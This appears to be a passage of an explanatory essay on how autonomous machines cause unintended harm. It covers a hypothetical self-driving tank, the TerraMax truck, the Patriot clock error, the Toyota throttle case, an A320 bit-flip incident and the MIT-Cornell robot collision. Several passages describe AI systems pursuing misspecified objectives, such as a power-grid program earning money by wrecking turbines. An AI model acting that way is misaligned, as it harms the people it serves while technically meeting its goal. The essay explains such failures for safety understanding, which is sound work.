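# How complex autonomous machines cause harm nobody intended

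## The tank example and the terms it needs

An autonomous machine acts for a time without a person choosing each of its actions. Examples include driverless cars, some weapons, and the software that runs parts of a power grid or a chemical plant. Occasionally such a machine does serious damage that its owners did not order and its designers did not foresee. Engineers who build reactors, chemical plants and aircraft have long studied how this happens. Artificial intelligence researchers began studying it seriously about ten years ago and borrowed many of the engineers' terms, sometimes changing their meaning.

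Suppose an army builds a tank that drives itself. It has no crew. A computer controls the engine, brakes and tracks, and an officer some distance away gives it a destination. On the way to a depot, it leaves the road and drives through a row of houses. Nobody ordered or wanted this, no enemy has tampered with the software, and nothing in the tank wishes the residents harm. A program computed a route that crossed the houses, and the tank was powerful enough to follow it. This tank is imaginary, but a real military truck has driven toward a building under the control of its own software.

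The accident requires physical power, control without a person choosing each action, and behaviour that the makers did not foresee. The same program in a toy car would only bump into a skirting board. A human driver in the tank would brake at the first garden fence. If the makers had foreseen the route, they would have written a rule against it.

Even careful makers are surprised by what their machines do. Driverless cars in San Francisco have crashed in new and unexpected ways, and Cummings's *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026) uses that experience to build a framework for finding the dangers of AI in weapons. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, argued that diplomats were neglecting the risk of accidents with autonomous weapons.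 They had mainly debated who would be accountable for a machine's choice of target. Accidents raise a wider problem, because a weapon can hurt people even when nobody meant it to attack anything.

### Harm without a wish to harm

Fiction about dangerous machines usually gives the machine a motive. In Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More Fantasia Than Terminator*, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, preferred the story of the broom in Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants the broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it carries out the task all too well, without ever rebelling. The trouble is that Mickey cares about many things in the room besides the water level and could hardly have listed them all.

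William Uther, an AI researcher interviewed online for *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #3*, drew the same contrast. He found problems like the broom's less worrying because the machine is generally not trying to hurt anyone. One reader objected that Uther had not thought through how badly such problems could go. Uther did accept that AI systems had already malfunctioned and killed people, and pointed to a 2007 news report about a robotic cannon. The reader seems to be right about heavy machinery, since a tank breaks through a wall the same way whatever the reason it was steered there.

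A case from San Diego shows how much damage a tank can do and how deliberate harm differs from an accident. On the evening of 17 May 1995 Shawn Nelson, an unemployed plumber and former army tank commander, drove through an open gate into a National Guard armoury, broke the padlock on an M60A3 tank and drove it away. The tank weighed about 57 tonnes fully loaded, as much as some 38 family cars, so at any given speed it had about 38 times a car's kinetic energy. Over six miles and about 25 minutes Nelson hit 40 cars, crushing some to a height of two and a half feet, and knocked down utility poles, which left about 5,100 households without electricity. The guns held no ammunition, and no bystander was hurt. California paid out $149,201 for the damage, most of it to vehicle owners and the gas and electricity company.

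Police learned of the theft within about a minute. They had nothing that could pierce the armour, and the tank kept going until it struck a highway barrier and lost a track. Officers then forced the hatch open and fatally shot Nelson. Police could not stop a self-driving tank this way because it has no driver.

Nelson's tank worked properly and went where he steered it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, Grey and Segerie (2025) use the term "misuse" for the equivalent in their field, in which a person sets out to do harm and the system may work exactly as its designers meant. After the theft, the Guard took the batteries out of 28 other tanks, tightened security at its armouries and moved its tanks to other bases. These measures guard against misuse, but they would not stop a tank whose own program steered it into the houses.

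A lack of malice does not reduce the damage. Residents who watched Nelson thought he was targeting property and avoiding people. If they were right, his intentions partly explain why nobody else got hurt. A self-driving tank will avoid people only if its makers have designed it to, and only as long as it can tell where the people are.

### The loop that drives the tank

UNIDIR describes an autonomous system as one that chooses its actions based on some assessment of its surroundings, usually to pursue goals that people set beforehand. In a vehicle, the computer senses the surroundings, builds a picture of them, plans and acts, and it repeats this loop many times a second. An error can enter at any of these steps. At ten loops a second, a tank moving at the M60A3's top speed of 45 miles an hour would travel two metres during each loop.

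The tank senses with cameras, laser scanners, a satellite-positioning receiver and gauges on its own machinery. Mud on a lens or a low sun spoils the measurements at the source. A sensor that stops working is easier to deal with than one that keeps sending wrong but believable readings. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy paper that uses fictional scenarios to explain failures, describes a windstorm that disrupts several sensors at a chemical plant. The control software still indicates that conditions are safe, so the operators leave the exhaust vents open, and chlorine drifts toward the city.

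Next the program combines the measurements into a picture of where the tank is, which ground will carry it, and what is moving nearby. A satellite fix that is ten metres out can place the tank on the road when it is in the front gardens. Software that labels camera images can mistake a pale wall for open ground. In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, driverless taxis slow down when they detect a face close to the windscreen. A concert advertisement goes up on city buses, the vision system registers the singer's printed face as a pedestrian, and taxis all over the country stop short, causing thousands of collisions. Only the picture is wrong in this case, since the brakes work properly and braking for a pedestrian is a sound rule.

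Then the planner chooses a path. A common method is to score every candidate path and take the one with the lowest score. Suppose the road to the depot is 900 metres long and the straight line is 300 metres, with a hedge and a house in the way. The designers, thinking of hedges and wrecked cars, told the planner to add 200 metres for each obstacle the hull can push through. The road then scores 900 and the straight line 300 + 2 × 200 = 700, so the tank takes the straight line. With a penalty of 400 metres per obstacle, the straight line would score 1,100 and the tank would stay on the road. No part is broken in either case, and the penalty the designers chose determines whether the tank drives through the house.

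Last, the computer sends commands to the engine, brakes and tracks. A command can go missing, a brake can seize, and the tank can slide on wet clay well past the stopping point the planner calculated.

The loop runs through the outside world because each movement changes what the sensors measure next. This lets a vehicle correct itself. If it drifts left, the cameras register the drift and the planner steers right. The same loop can also prolong an error. When the tank knocks down the first wall, dust covers the cameras, and the program falls back on its stored map, which shows a clear road ahead.

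### The terms

The tank example shows how the basic terms differ. A *specification* states what the machine is supposed to do, such as stop within 30 metres of receiving an order to halt. A *fault* is a defect in the machine, such as a piece of code that drops the halt order if it arrives while the map is updating. Such a fault can go unnoticed for years. A *failure* is the moment the machine stops doing what it should, which happens here when the order arrives during an update and the tank keeps moving. The tank is now in a *hazard*, a state that can lead to an accident, because it is moving and commands have no effect on it. It may end up in a sandbank if it is on an empty firing range, but if it is in a town and hits houses, the result is an *accident*, an unplanned event that causes harm nobody intended.

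The sequence of events can stop at any point, and it can also start in the middle. A tank that drives at full speed through fog, as its specification allows, is in a hazardous state even though it has no fault. Searching the machine for defects will therefore not find every danger.

Failure is the hardest of these terms to define. UNIDIR takes its definition from a 2012 US Defense Department directive, which includes any inability of the system "to perform as intended or designed". By this definition, the tank that took the straight line failed, because it performed as designed but not as intended. UNIDIR adds that a failed system may keep running in a very altered way. For a tank, this is worse than stopping, because a stopped tank seldom crushes anything. Weapons are meant to do harm, so UNIDIR also refines the term "accident" for them, counting harm to people nobody meant to hurt and harm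 at a time or place nobody intended.

*Autonomy* means acting for a time without a person choosing each action, and it comes in degrees. A distant driver controls every turn of a radio-controlled tank. A tank that follows a buried cable is automated, meaning that fixed rules govern it and allow no deviation. A tank that receives a destination and works out its own route is autonomous. None of these tanks requires artificial intelligence, since programmers could write even the route planner entirely by hand. Many AI programs, such as one that labels photographs, control no vehicle.

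*Opacity* means that a system's makers cannot tell from its inner workings what it will do. Suppose that the tank's program for telling road from wall is a neural network, a large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted using example photographs. The engineers can print out every number and still not know whether a white wall at sunset will count as road until they test it. Hand-written software is easier to follow line by line, but a large system of it can also become opaque when its parts affect one another in ways that the operators can only infer.

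### Three different mistakes

When the tank is standing in somebody's kitchen, investigators want to know how its behaviour relates to its specification.

The tank may have departed from its specification. The specification required a stop within 30 metres, but the code dropped the order and the tank did not stop. An engineer can in principle find such a mistake by comparing the machine with the specification, and fix it by changing the machine.

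The specification may also have been wrong. In that case, the document set the penalty at 200 metres per obstacle, the programmers coded it faithfully, and the program passed every test against the document. Mickey's broom is an example of this kind of error, and so is a hypothetical program, invented by Arnold and Toner, that switches power stations on and off to earn the most money. In a long heat wave it makes huge profits by driving the turbines up and down, and dozens of them break because nobody had told the program to count wear on the equipment. Checking such a machine against its specification will not reveal the error. Someone has to compare the specification with what people want, and much of that has never been written down.

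The remaining possibility is that no specification covered the situation. Builders put up the houses last spring, and the cameras show walls where the map still shows a track across a field. Nobody wrote down what the tank should do when the map and cameras disagree, so whatever it does next neither follows nor violates a specification.

The same failure can sometimes be described as either a wrong specification or a missing one. In another fictional case from Arnold and Toner, navigation apps send drivers around a blocked motorway near Los Angeles on side roads that are quiet because a wildfire has emptied the neighbourhood. Either the rule "prefer roads with little traffic" was wrong, or it was reasonable and a rule for fires was missing. Arnold and Toner classify the case under specification. The distinction matters to the designer mostly because a wrong rule needs rewriting, while a missing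 one calls for a safe default, such as stopping, that applies when no rule does.

Their own classification instead has three kinds of failure. In a failure of robustness, unusual inputs make a system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator meant. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. A robustness failure may be a departure from the specification or a gap in it, depending on whether anyone had written a requirement for that input. An assurance failure can add to the harm from any earlier mistake. If the officer's radio link is down, for example, the officer cannot stop the tank from driving through a second and third house, whichever mistake sent it into the first.

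AI researchers' use of the word "accident" comes largely from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. In the passage that UNIDIR quotes, they define accidents as "unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems" and list the causes as a wrong objective function (the formula that scores how well the system is doing), carelessness about the learning process, and other errors in building the system. A wrong objective function is a wrong specification in mathematical form. This definition is narrower than the engineers' because it covers only systems that learn from data. It leaves out accidents caused by a tank's seized brake or hand-written planner, even though the harm to the people in the houses would be the same.

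Grey and Segerie later drew the line in yet another place. They use "misalignment" for systems that work as programmed but pursue something other than what people wanted, and "accidents" for what happens when complex systems interact in unexpected ways despite good intentions. Under these definitions, the tank that counted a house as equal to 200 metres is a case of misalignment.

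## Software faults, and a military truck that drove toward a building

On 3 November 2007, eleven driverless vehicles set off around a disused air base in Victorville, California, in the final of the Urban Challenge, a race organised by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. They had to obey traffic rules, merge, park and pass one another on streets they shared with thirty cars driven by professionals. The crowd's favourite was TerraMax, a 12-ton truck that a team led by the manufacturer Oshkosh had built on a Marine Corps vehicle.

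Chen and colleagues, who worked on the truck, reconstructed its race in *TerraMax* (2008). The truck stopped in a parking lot for about 17 minutes. Its planner, which listed waypoints for the truck to drive through in order, had produced duplicates, and two identical waypoints give no direction to drive in. Then the satellite positioning drifted, as it does slightly even when a receiver stands still. The planner treated the drift as movement and produced a different output, and the truck began to move. Just afterwards the driving program crashed. The truck no longer responded to commands and rolled toward a building until officials halted it with a radio stop that did not depend on the crashed program.

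Other accounts agree on the outline but differ on details. DARPA wrote that TerraMax "went awry in a parking lot" and stopped moments before entering the old commissary, a military grocery shop. Oren (2007), in *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, reported that the truck froze for twenty minutes, suddenly accelerated, jumped a kerb and headed for the old post exchange, a general store. Oren was watching a different junction at the time and heard this from the staff, so the team's reconstruction is better evidence for the order of events. MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* reported only that the truck nearly hit a building.

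The fault in the code caused two failures. First the truck stalled, which blocked a corner of a parking lot but endangered nobody. Anyone watching in the sixteenth minute could reasonably have judged it useless but safe. Then the driving program crashed, which was dangerous because the 12-ton truck was moving and no command had any effect. There was no accident, because the building was empty and the emergency stop worked. The organisers had prepared for such a failure. A chase vehicle with an emergency stop control followed every robot, and a central operations room could stop all the robots at once.

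The bug came from last-minute changes to the software. TerraMax had already qualified as one of eleven finalists at a demanding eight-day event, to which DARPA invited 35 of the 89 teams that applied. One course there required each robot to find an assigned space between parked cars, pull in and back out again. But a changed program can behave differently, so a test passed by the old version is weaker evidence about the new one than it appears to be. The teams also could not rehearse the race itself, because DARPA gave them the list of checkpoints only five minutes before the start.

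In December 2007 the team ran the truck again for more than 78 miles, longer than the race course. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it used the corrected software. If it did, the run is some evidence that the repair worked. If it used the old code, the trouble-free run shows only that the fault seldom appears and that a long test drive can miss it.

Like TerraMax, the Cornell team's car had trouble in the final. It stalled in a traffic circle that afternoon, and a team member told Oren that a bug in a throttle controller was responsible. These capable engineers had written the software themselves, but its behaviour still surprised them.

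### Why software surprises its authors

Unlike a brake pad, which thins and squeals before it fails, software does not wear out. A faulty line of code is as faulty on the first day as in the tenth year, and it has no visible effect until certain conditions trigger it. A program's long record of good service therefore shows mainly that those conditions have been rare. If the conditions change, as when an army moves a machine to a different climate or gives it a different job, the record loses much of its value.

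A mistake in the design of a program goes into every vehicle that runs it, whereas a badly cast brake disc affects one vehicle or one batch. A spare computer running the same code on the same measurements will usually make the same mistake at the same moment, so it protects against a burnt-out circuit but gives little protection against a bug.

Physical structures are also easier to test because small changes in load produce small changes in stress, so engineers can take a few measurements and infer what happens in between. A bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will hold 15. Programs, however, choose between branches at many points, where the smallest change in input can produce a completely different output. When TerraMax's satellite position reading drifted, its plan changed, even though the truck had not moved and the parking lot was the same.

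The imaginary tank's choice of route has such a point. The road scores 900, and the straight route scores 300 plus two penalties, one for the hedge and one for the house. If each penalty is 301 metres, the straight route scores 902 and the tank keeps to the road. If each is 299 metres, the straight route scores 898 and the tank drives through the house. Somebody chose the penalty by judgement, and a change of two metres is enough to send the tank through the house instead of along the road. A tester who tried penalties of 310, 400 and 500 would have seen the tank keep to the road each time.

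Testers cannot try every combination of conditions, because each added condition multiplies the number of combinations. Suppose the tank's behaviour depends on 30 conditions that are each either on or off, such as reverse gear engaged, satellite signal present, map update in progress or lens dirty. If the conditions are independent, they can combine in 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, ways. At one test per second, testing them all would take 34 years. Ten more conditions would multiply the number of tests by 1,024 and increase the time to nearly 35,000 years. A real vehicle program has far more than 40 conditions, and many of them, such as speed, have thousands of possible values.

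Testing is less hopeless than this argument can make it look, because a failure seldom depends on all thirty conditions. If it depends on only two, there are 435 pairs of conditions and four possible settings for each pair, which makes 1,740 cases. Each test covers 435 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests could cover them all. Good design also reduces the number of tests. If the thirty conditions fall into three groups of ten, and the programmers have made sure that no group can affect another, testers can check each group separately, and 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 tests replace a billion. This no longer works if the groups share data without the designers' knowledge, which became one of the accusations in the Toyota case below.

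Counting conditions also leaves out their order and how long the machine has been running. TerraMax failed because a stall was followed by a drift in position and then by movement. Some faults depend only on running time, and testers who switch the machine off every evening will miss those that take more than a day to appear.

### The clock at Dhahran

A fault of that sort contributed to 28 deaths in the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* (Los Angeles Times, May 1991) reported that the attack also wounded 97 people and that the Patriot missiles protecting the area never fired. The Patriot system caused harm only by failing to stop a weapon that somebody had fired on purpose. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government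 for Congress, traced the failure to the system's software.

A Patriot battery first searches the sky with its radar until it detects a possible missile. Its computer then predicts where a Scud would be a moment later and processes radar signals only from that small region, called the range gate. If an object appears there, the system confirms it as a Scud and tracks it. If the computer puts the range gate in the wrong place, the system finds nothing there, so it doesn't confirm the target and the battery doesn't fire.

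The prediction uses the missile's speed and the time since the last radar detection. The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. Its binary digits, 0.000110011001100..., go on forever. The computer's registers, the slots where it does its arithmetic, held only 24 bits, so it dropped the remaining digits. According to Florida State University's *patriot*, a short teaching note, the stored value was 0.099999905. Each tick therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds.

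After 100 hours the clock had ticked 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 times. Multiplying by the loss per tick, more precisely 0.000000095367 seconds, gives 0.3433 seconds, the figure GAO published. The target covers well over a kilometre and a half in one second, and GAO put the resulting shift of the range gate at 687 metres.

The last figure, a shift of 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds, implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second, but GAO's text gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres a second. At that speed the shift is about 575 metres, and the table shows both figures.

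| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift published by GAO (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 414 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 percent. Israeli crews had measured a 20 percent shift after 8 hours. Because the error grows in proportion to time, the shift would reach 50 percent after about 20 hours. At the same rate, the shift in the battery at Dhahran had reached 250 percent.

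Rounding alone does not explain the miss, though, as the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out in 1992 in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are slow by a third of a second, the errors cancel when it subtracts one from the other. Skeel reported that, according to further inquiries, programmers had modified the twenty-year-old code to handle fast ballistic missiles, and one of their changes was a more accurate routine for converting clock time. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer then subtracted a slightly wrong time from a nearly right one, which was worse than using the old, inaccurate conversion throughout. After 100 hours, a true interval of one second would come out as 1.34 seconds.

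It is debatable whether the rounding itself was a fault. The designers had planned for a mobile battery in Europe that would shoot at aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound and run for only a few hours at each site to avoid detection. The approximation was good enough for that job. In Saudi Arabia, the army parked the batteries permanently beside air bases and ports and left them switched on. Nobody had written a specification for this use, and the Patriot had never been used against a Scud before.

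The army's Patriot project office received the Israeli measurements on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, and released corrected software on 16 February. Officials assumed that other crews did not run their systems continuously for eight hours or more. They never used the data to calculate how long a battery could run before it became useless, though the calculation was simple. On 21 February they sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not specify how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The new software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

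The clock error explains why the battery did not fire. This explanation is unusually well established, because GAO's staff examined the machine instructions and checked the arithmetic of the repair. However, Skeel noted serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a correct clock might not have saved the 28 soldiers.

### The dispute over Toyota's throttle

Investigators rarely identify a software fault this clearly. For more than a decade, Toyota drivers reported that their cars had sped up by themselves. Engineers with access to the code have disagreed about whether software was ever the cause.

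In older cars, a mechanical linkage connected the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. From the 2002 model year, Toyota's Camry had an electronic system instead. Sensors measured the pedal's position, a computer calculated how far to open the throttle, and a small motor moved it. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked NASA's engineers to find out whether this system could open the throttle on its own. They published their findings in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011).

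The engineers concentrated on the 2005 Camry and had unrestricted access to its design and code. They described two ways the electronics might cause a surge without leaving an error code. One required two electrical faults in the pedal sensors, each within a narrow range of resistance, which together would imitate a foot on the pedal. In one customer's pedal, they found a tin whisker, a thin strand of metal that had grown between two contacts and caused the first of the two faults. However, warranty records did not show the error codes that such faults should leave.

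The other way this could happen was a software malfunction in the main processor that opened the throttle, left the fuel and ignition working properly, and went undetected by a second processor that checked the first. Over about four months, the software team used automated tools and models to examine more than 280,000 lines of code and found no way for such a malfunction to occur. Engineers also exposed six cars, all from drivers who had complained, to radio fields several times stronger than certification requires. Some engines slowed or stalled, but no throttle opened in these tests.

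NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large surges that drivers had described, but added that a lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". The government's public statements went further, treating NASA's failure to find an electronic cause as proof that none existed. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, as saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." The U.S. Department of Transportation recognised two mechanical causes, sticking pedals and trapped pedals.

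A third explanation is that the driver, meaning to brake, presses the accelerator. The car surges, the driver pushes harder, and the brakes seem to have failed, but mechanics later find nothing wrong. More than half of the complaints described a large throttle opening with no known cause, often with brakes that seemed not to work, and inspections typically found no defect in the throttle or the brakes. Reports did not jump across Toyota's models when the company introduced the electronic throttle, but they did rise when the subject was in the news. These patterns favour human error only moderately, because a brief software malfunction that disappears when the engine restarts would also leave nothing for inspectors to find. NASA reviewed research on drivers and accepted that pressing the wrong pedal causes some of these events, but found no way to estimate how many.

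The question reached a jury in 2013. According to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013), Jean Bookout, 76, left an Oklahoma freeway in a 2005 Camry in 2007, sped down the off-ramp and crashed. She was seriously injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued Toyota.

Their main software witness was Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded systems, the computers built into other machines. The Camry's main processor ran 24 separate programs, called tasks, and its operating system kept a list with one bit for each, set to 1 if the task should run and 0 if it should not. Under Barr's theory, if something changed a 1 to a 0, that task would silently stop while the others carried on. One task, which the court called Task X, calculated the throttle setting from the pedal's position. If it stopped while the throttle was open, the throttle could stay open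 whatever the driver did with the pedals. Barr testified that this had more likely than not happened to Bookout, and that other tasks might have stopped too. In one test, after a task stopped, a car's throttle stayed stuck for 30 seconds at over 90 miles an hour, and no safety mechanism intervened.

Philip Koopman, a second expert for the plaintiffs, testified on 11 October about single points of failure, which are parts whose failure can cause harm on its own because nothing else guards against it (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consulting firm, listed the experts' other criticisms, including weak protection against a task overrunning its share of memory and thousands of global variables, which are pieces of data that any part of a program can change. Global variables make testing harder because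 they link conditions that could otherwise be tested separately. If thirty conditions all touch the same data, testers cannot divide them into three groups of ten.

The two inquiries contradict each other about how the car's data was protected. NASA's engineers listed error-correcting memory and duplicate copies of critical data among the car's defences. Barr testified that the task list and the throttle setting had neither. If he was right, a single flipped bit could stop Task X, and NASA's view that the system was robust was partly based on a mistake.

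Barr's theory has its own difficulty. According to the trial materials, the second processor ran a check for this situation. If Task X had died and the driver then pressed or released the brake, the check would cut the throttle to idle within about a fifth of a second and stall the engine some three seconds later. The check would not trigger if the driver already had a foot on the brake when the task died and kept it there. But Barr also held that the brakes had lost power because the vacuum that assists them had run out. NASA's engineers found that this happens when a driver pumps the pedal with the throttle wide open, and pumping should have triggered the check. Both parts of the theory could perhaps be true, but they are hard to reconcile.

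The plaintiffs' strongest physical evidence was the skid marks. Koopman (2014) reports that the car left 150 feet of them, which the plaintiffs took to mean that the throttle was open while the driver braked. The marks are evidence against the simplest version of the pedal-error explanation, in which the driver never brakes, because they show that something was slowing the wheels. They are weaker evidence about whether the throttle was open at the time, or which pedal Bookout had pressed a few seconds earlier.

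The jury found against Toyota on 24 October 2013, according to *Toyota's killer firmware* (Dunn, 2013). It awarded each victim $1.5 million and found that the company had shown reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury could set punitive damages. *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Center for Auto Safety, 2013) includes a statement by Barr, who argued that NASA's team had merely failed to find the defects that his own team found.

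He had found weaknesses in the software, probably serious ones. Nobody showed that any of them had caused a failure in Bookout's car, but a civil jury does not need that degree of certainty. Examining the car could not settle the question, because it had no means of recording the state of its software before a crash. More test driving could not settle it either. NASA put the rate of reported surges at about one in 1.4 billion miles, so a test fleet could drive for years without a surge even if every report described a real software failure. The verdict and the NASA study are compatible if each is taken only for what it established. The software could have failed dangerously, and nobody has shown how often it did, if ever. Drivers pressing the wrong pedal remains the most likely cause of some unknown share of the other crashes.

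### A flipped bit in an airliner

Barr's theory depended on a flipped bit, which can be caused by a bug elsewhere in the program or by radiation. Cosmic rays and other energetic particles sometimes strike a memory cell and turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. Engineers call this a single event upset. It doesn't damage the chip, so someone examining the chip afterwards won't find a mark.

An aircraft at cruising height has much less air above it to absorb such particles than a car does. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. Several passengers were hurt, and the crew diverted to Tampa. On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. It called for urgent repairs to about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, more than half of those in service,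 and regulators ordered airlines to make the repairs before flying passengers again. Airlines cancelled flights around the world during one of the busiest US travel weekends of the year.

An A320 pilot steers with a small stick that has no mechanical link to the control surfaces. Computers read the stick's position and move the surfaces to match. Airbus traced the problem to one of these computers, which controls the elevators and ailerons, the hinged surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Mechanics could fix most of the fleet in a few hours by loading an earlier version of the software, but some older aircraft needed new hardware.

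Airlines cannot keep radiation away from their aircraft, so safety depends on how the software handles the wrong values that radiation can cause. It can compare copies of the data, reject a value that no real aircraft could produce, or pass the value on to the elevators. Since going back to the older version was an acceptable repair, the newer one was presumably worse at handling wrong values. As at Dhahran and in the TerraMax truck, an update had introduced the weakness, and this update reached thousands of aircraft before anyone noticed the problem.

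Testers could easily miss such a fault, because one megabyte of memory contains about 8.4 million bits and any of them can flip at any moment during a calculation. Nearly all of these flips are harmless. Airbus's explanation also rests partly on inference, because this kind of upset leaves no trace once the computer overwrites the memory cell. But airliners, unlike the 2005 Camry, carry recorders that log both the pilots' commands and the movements of the control surfaces, so the investigators could check whether a pilot had pushed the stick.

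## Accidents in which the parts work and the combination fails

In an *interaction accident*, each part behaves as designed but the combination does harm, so an inspector who checks the parts one by one will find nothing wrong. The Patriot battery at Dhahran, by contrast, missed its target because of a flaw in one program. Real accidents seldom fit the definition exactly, because investigators often find an ordinary fault as well and must decide how much of the accident it explains.

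### Two robot cars at a junction

One of the first well-documented collisions between two full-size driverless vehicles happened in the same race in which TerraMax rolled toward a building. About four and a half hours after the start, MIT's Land Rover and Cornell's Chevrolet Tahoe hit each other at walking pace, and both were scraped. The teams pooled their logs, and *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened*, by Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, reconstructs what each car's software was doing up to the impact.

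MIT's car detected obstacles with laser scanners. An early version of its software labelled anything about the size of a car as a car, but it mislabelled too many things in cluttered streets. The team switched to classifying objects by whether they were moving, which was easier to determine. But as the car drove along, more of a wall or a parked vehicle came into view, and the laser returns shifted as if the object itself had moved. To reduce these false detections, the team set a threshold of 3.0 metres per second, about the speed of a slow run. The software treated anything slower as a fixed obstacle and steered around it, and it closed off the stretch of road ahead of anything faster.

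Cornell's team had the same noisy laser data but handled it differently. Its software estimated which returns belonged to which object, and when an estimate was wrong, an obstacle could appear on its map where the road was empty. The junction made this worse because the software drew lanes as straight lines between the map's waypoints, and at this sharp corner concrete barriers filled much of that lane. A tiny change in a barrier's measured position could make the way look blocked.

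Cornell's car crept into the junction, stopping and starting. For about two seconds it detected an obstacle that wasn't there, and it backed up by about its own length. It went forward, stopped again, dropped the requirement to stay in its lane and started a timed wait. Its designers had forbidden a second reverse so that the car wouldn't go back and forth forever.

MIT's car came up from behind. It should have queued behind the DARPA chase vehicle that was following Cornell's car, but a bug had made the lane three metres too wide on its map, so it drove past on the left to the stop line. Nothing was coming from the left, and it set off around what its map showed as a cluster of fixed objects. Just then, Cornell's software found a clear path, and Cornell's car moved forward at about 1.5 metres per second. MIT's software would have registered it as a moving vehicle and given way only if it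 had been travelling faster than 3.0 metres per second. MIT's car therefore turned right, close across the front of Cornell's, to line up with the lane beyond. MIT's planner lost its last clear path 550 milliseconds before the impact, with about a metre left. Cornell's planner had ignored MIT's car because it was outside the lane, and began tracking it as a moving object only one second before the cars touched.

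Fletcher and colleagues list seven contributing factors. The last column of the table shows what each design choice was good for.

| Factor | Car | What the choice was good for |
|---|---|---|
| Lane drawn too wide | MIT | Nothing here, since the code smoothed the map past the point where two lanes merged |
| No tracking of slow-moving objects | MIT | Fewer false reports of moving walls |
| Phantom obstacles from wrongly grouped laser returns | Cornell | One map that follows each obstacle as a separate object |
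| No allowance for a stopped vehicle setting off | MIT | No need to label objects as vehicles, which had gone wrong in an earlier test |
| No allowance for a vehicle alongside in a junction | Cornell | A planner that could disregard objects outside its lane |
| Too strong a pull toward the lane ahead | MIT | Getting out of the way of oncoming traffic quickly |
| Lane drawn too narrow | Cornell | A simple lane model that works on straight roads and gentle curves |

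Only the lane that was too wide is a plain bug, which a programmer can correct without making anything else worse. The other six are "more than just bugs", in the teams' words, because they come from trade-offs. If MIT had lowered its threshold to 1.0 metre per second, its software would have registered the Cornell car, but it would also have mistaken more walls for moving objects and braked for them.

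Without the bug, MIT's car would have waited in the queue and not collided with Cornell's car, but it would still have been unable to recognise a slow-moving car. It had two other incidents with slow-moving cars that day, and the teams' account does not connect the lane bug with either. An hour and a half before the collision with Cornell's car, it had collided with another team's car, Caroline, which crept toward it and which its software also treated as fixed. Later it turned across the path of a third slow-moving car, without contact.

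Human drivers handle such encounters by guessing what the other driver is about to do. DARPA's professional drivers could not make eye contact with the robots, so they began watching the robots' front wheels. One of these drivers met Cornell's car stopped in the wrong lane and drove up on the kerb to get past, although there was room on the road.

### A controller that drifts when nothing happens

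An interaction needs only two parts, and both can be inside one machine. A thermostat always follows the same rule. An adaptive controller keeps estimating how its machine responds and adjusts its rule to match, which helps when a tank takes on a heavy load or moves from tarmac to mud. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers found that such a controller could run smoothly for a long time, suddenly start to oscillate, and then settle down again. They call this bursting. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) attributes it to the lack of information in calm conditions.

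A small example shows how it works. Suppose the tank's speed follows this rule from one second to the next, with speed in metres per second and throttle in notches:

next speed = 0.9 × speed + 0.2 × throttle

At a steady 10 metres per second, the throttle is at 5, because 0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 10. The controller has to estimate the numbers 0.9 and 0.2 from measurements. On a long flat road, it measures a speed of 10, a throttle of 5 and a next speed of 10 every time. Many pairs of numbers fit those measurements equally well. For example, 0.96 and 0.08 also give 0.96 × 10 + 0.08 × 5 = 10. Small measurement errors can therefore move the estimates from the true pair to a false one while the predictions remain accurate.

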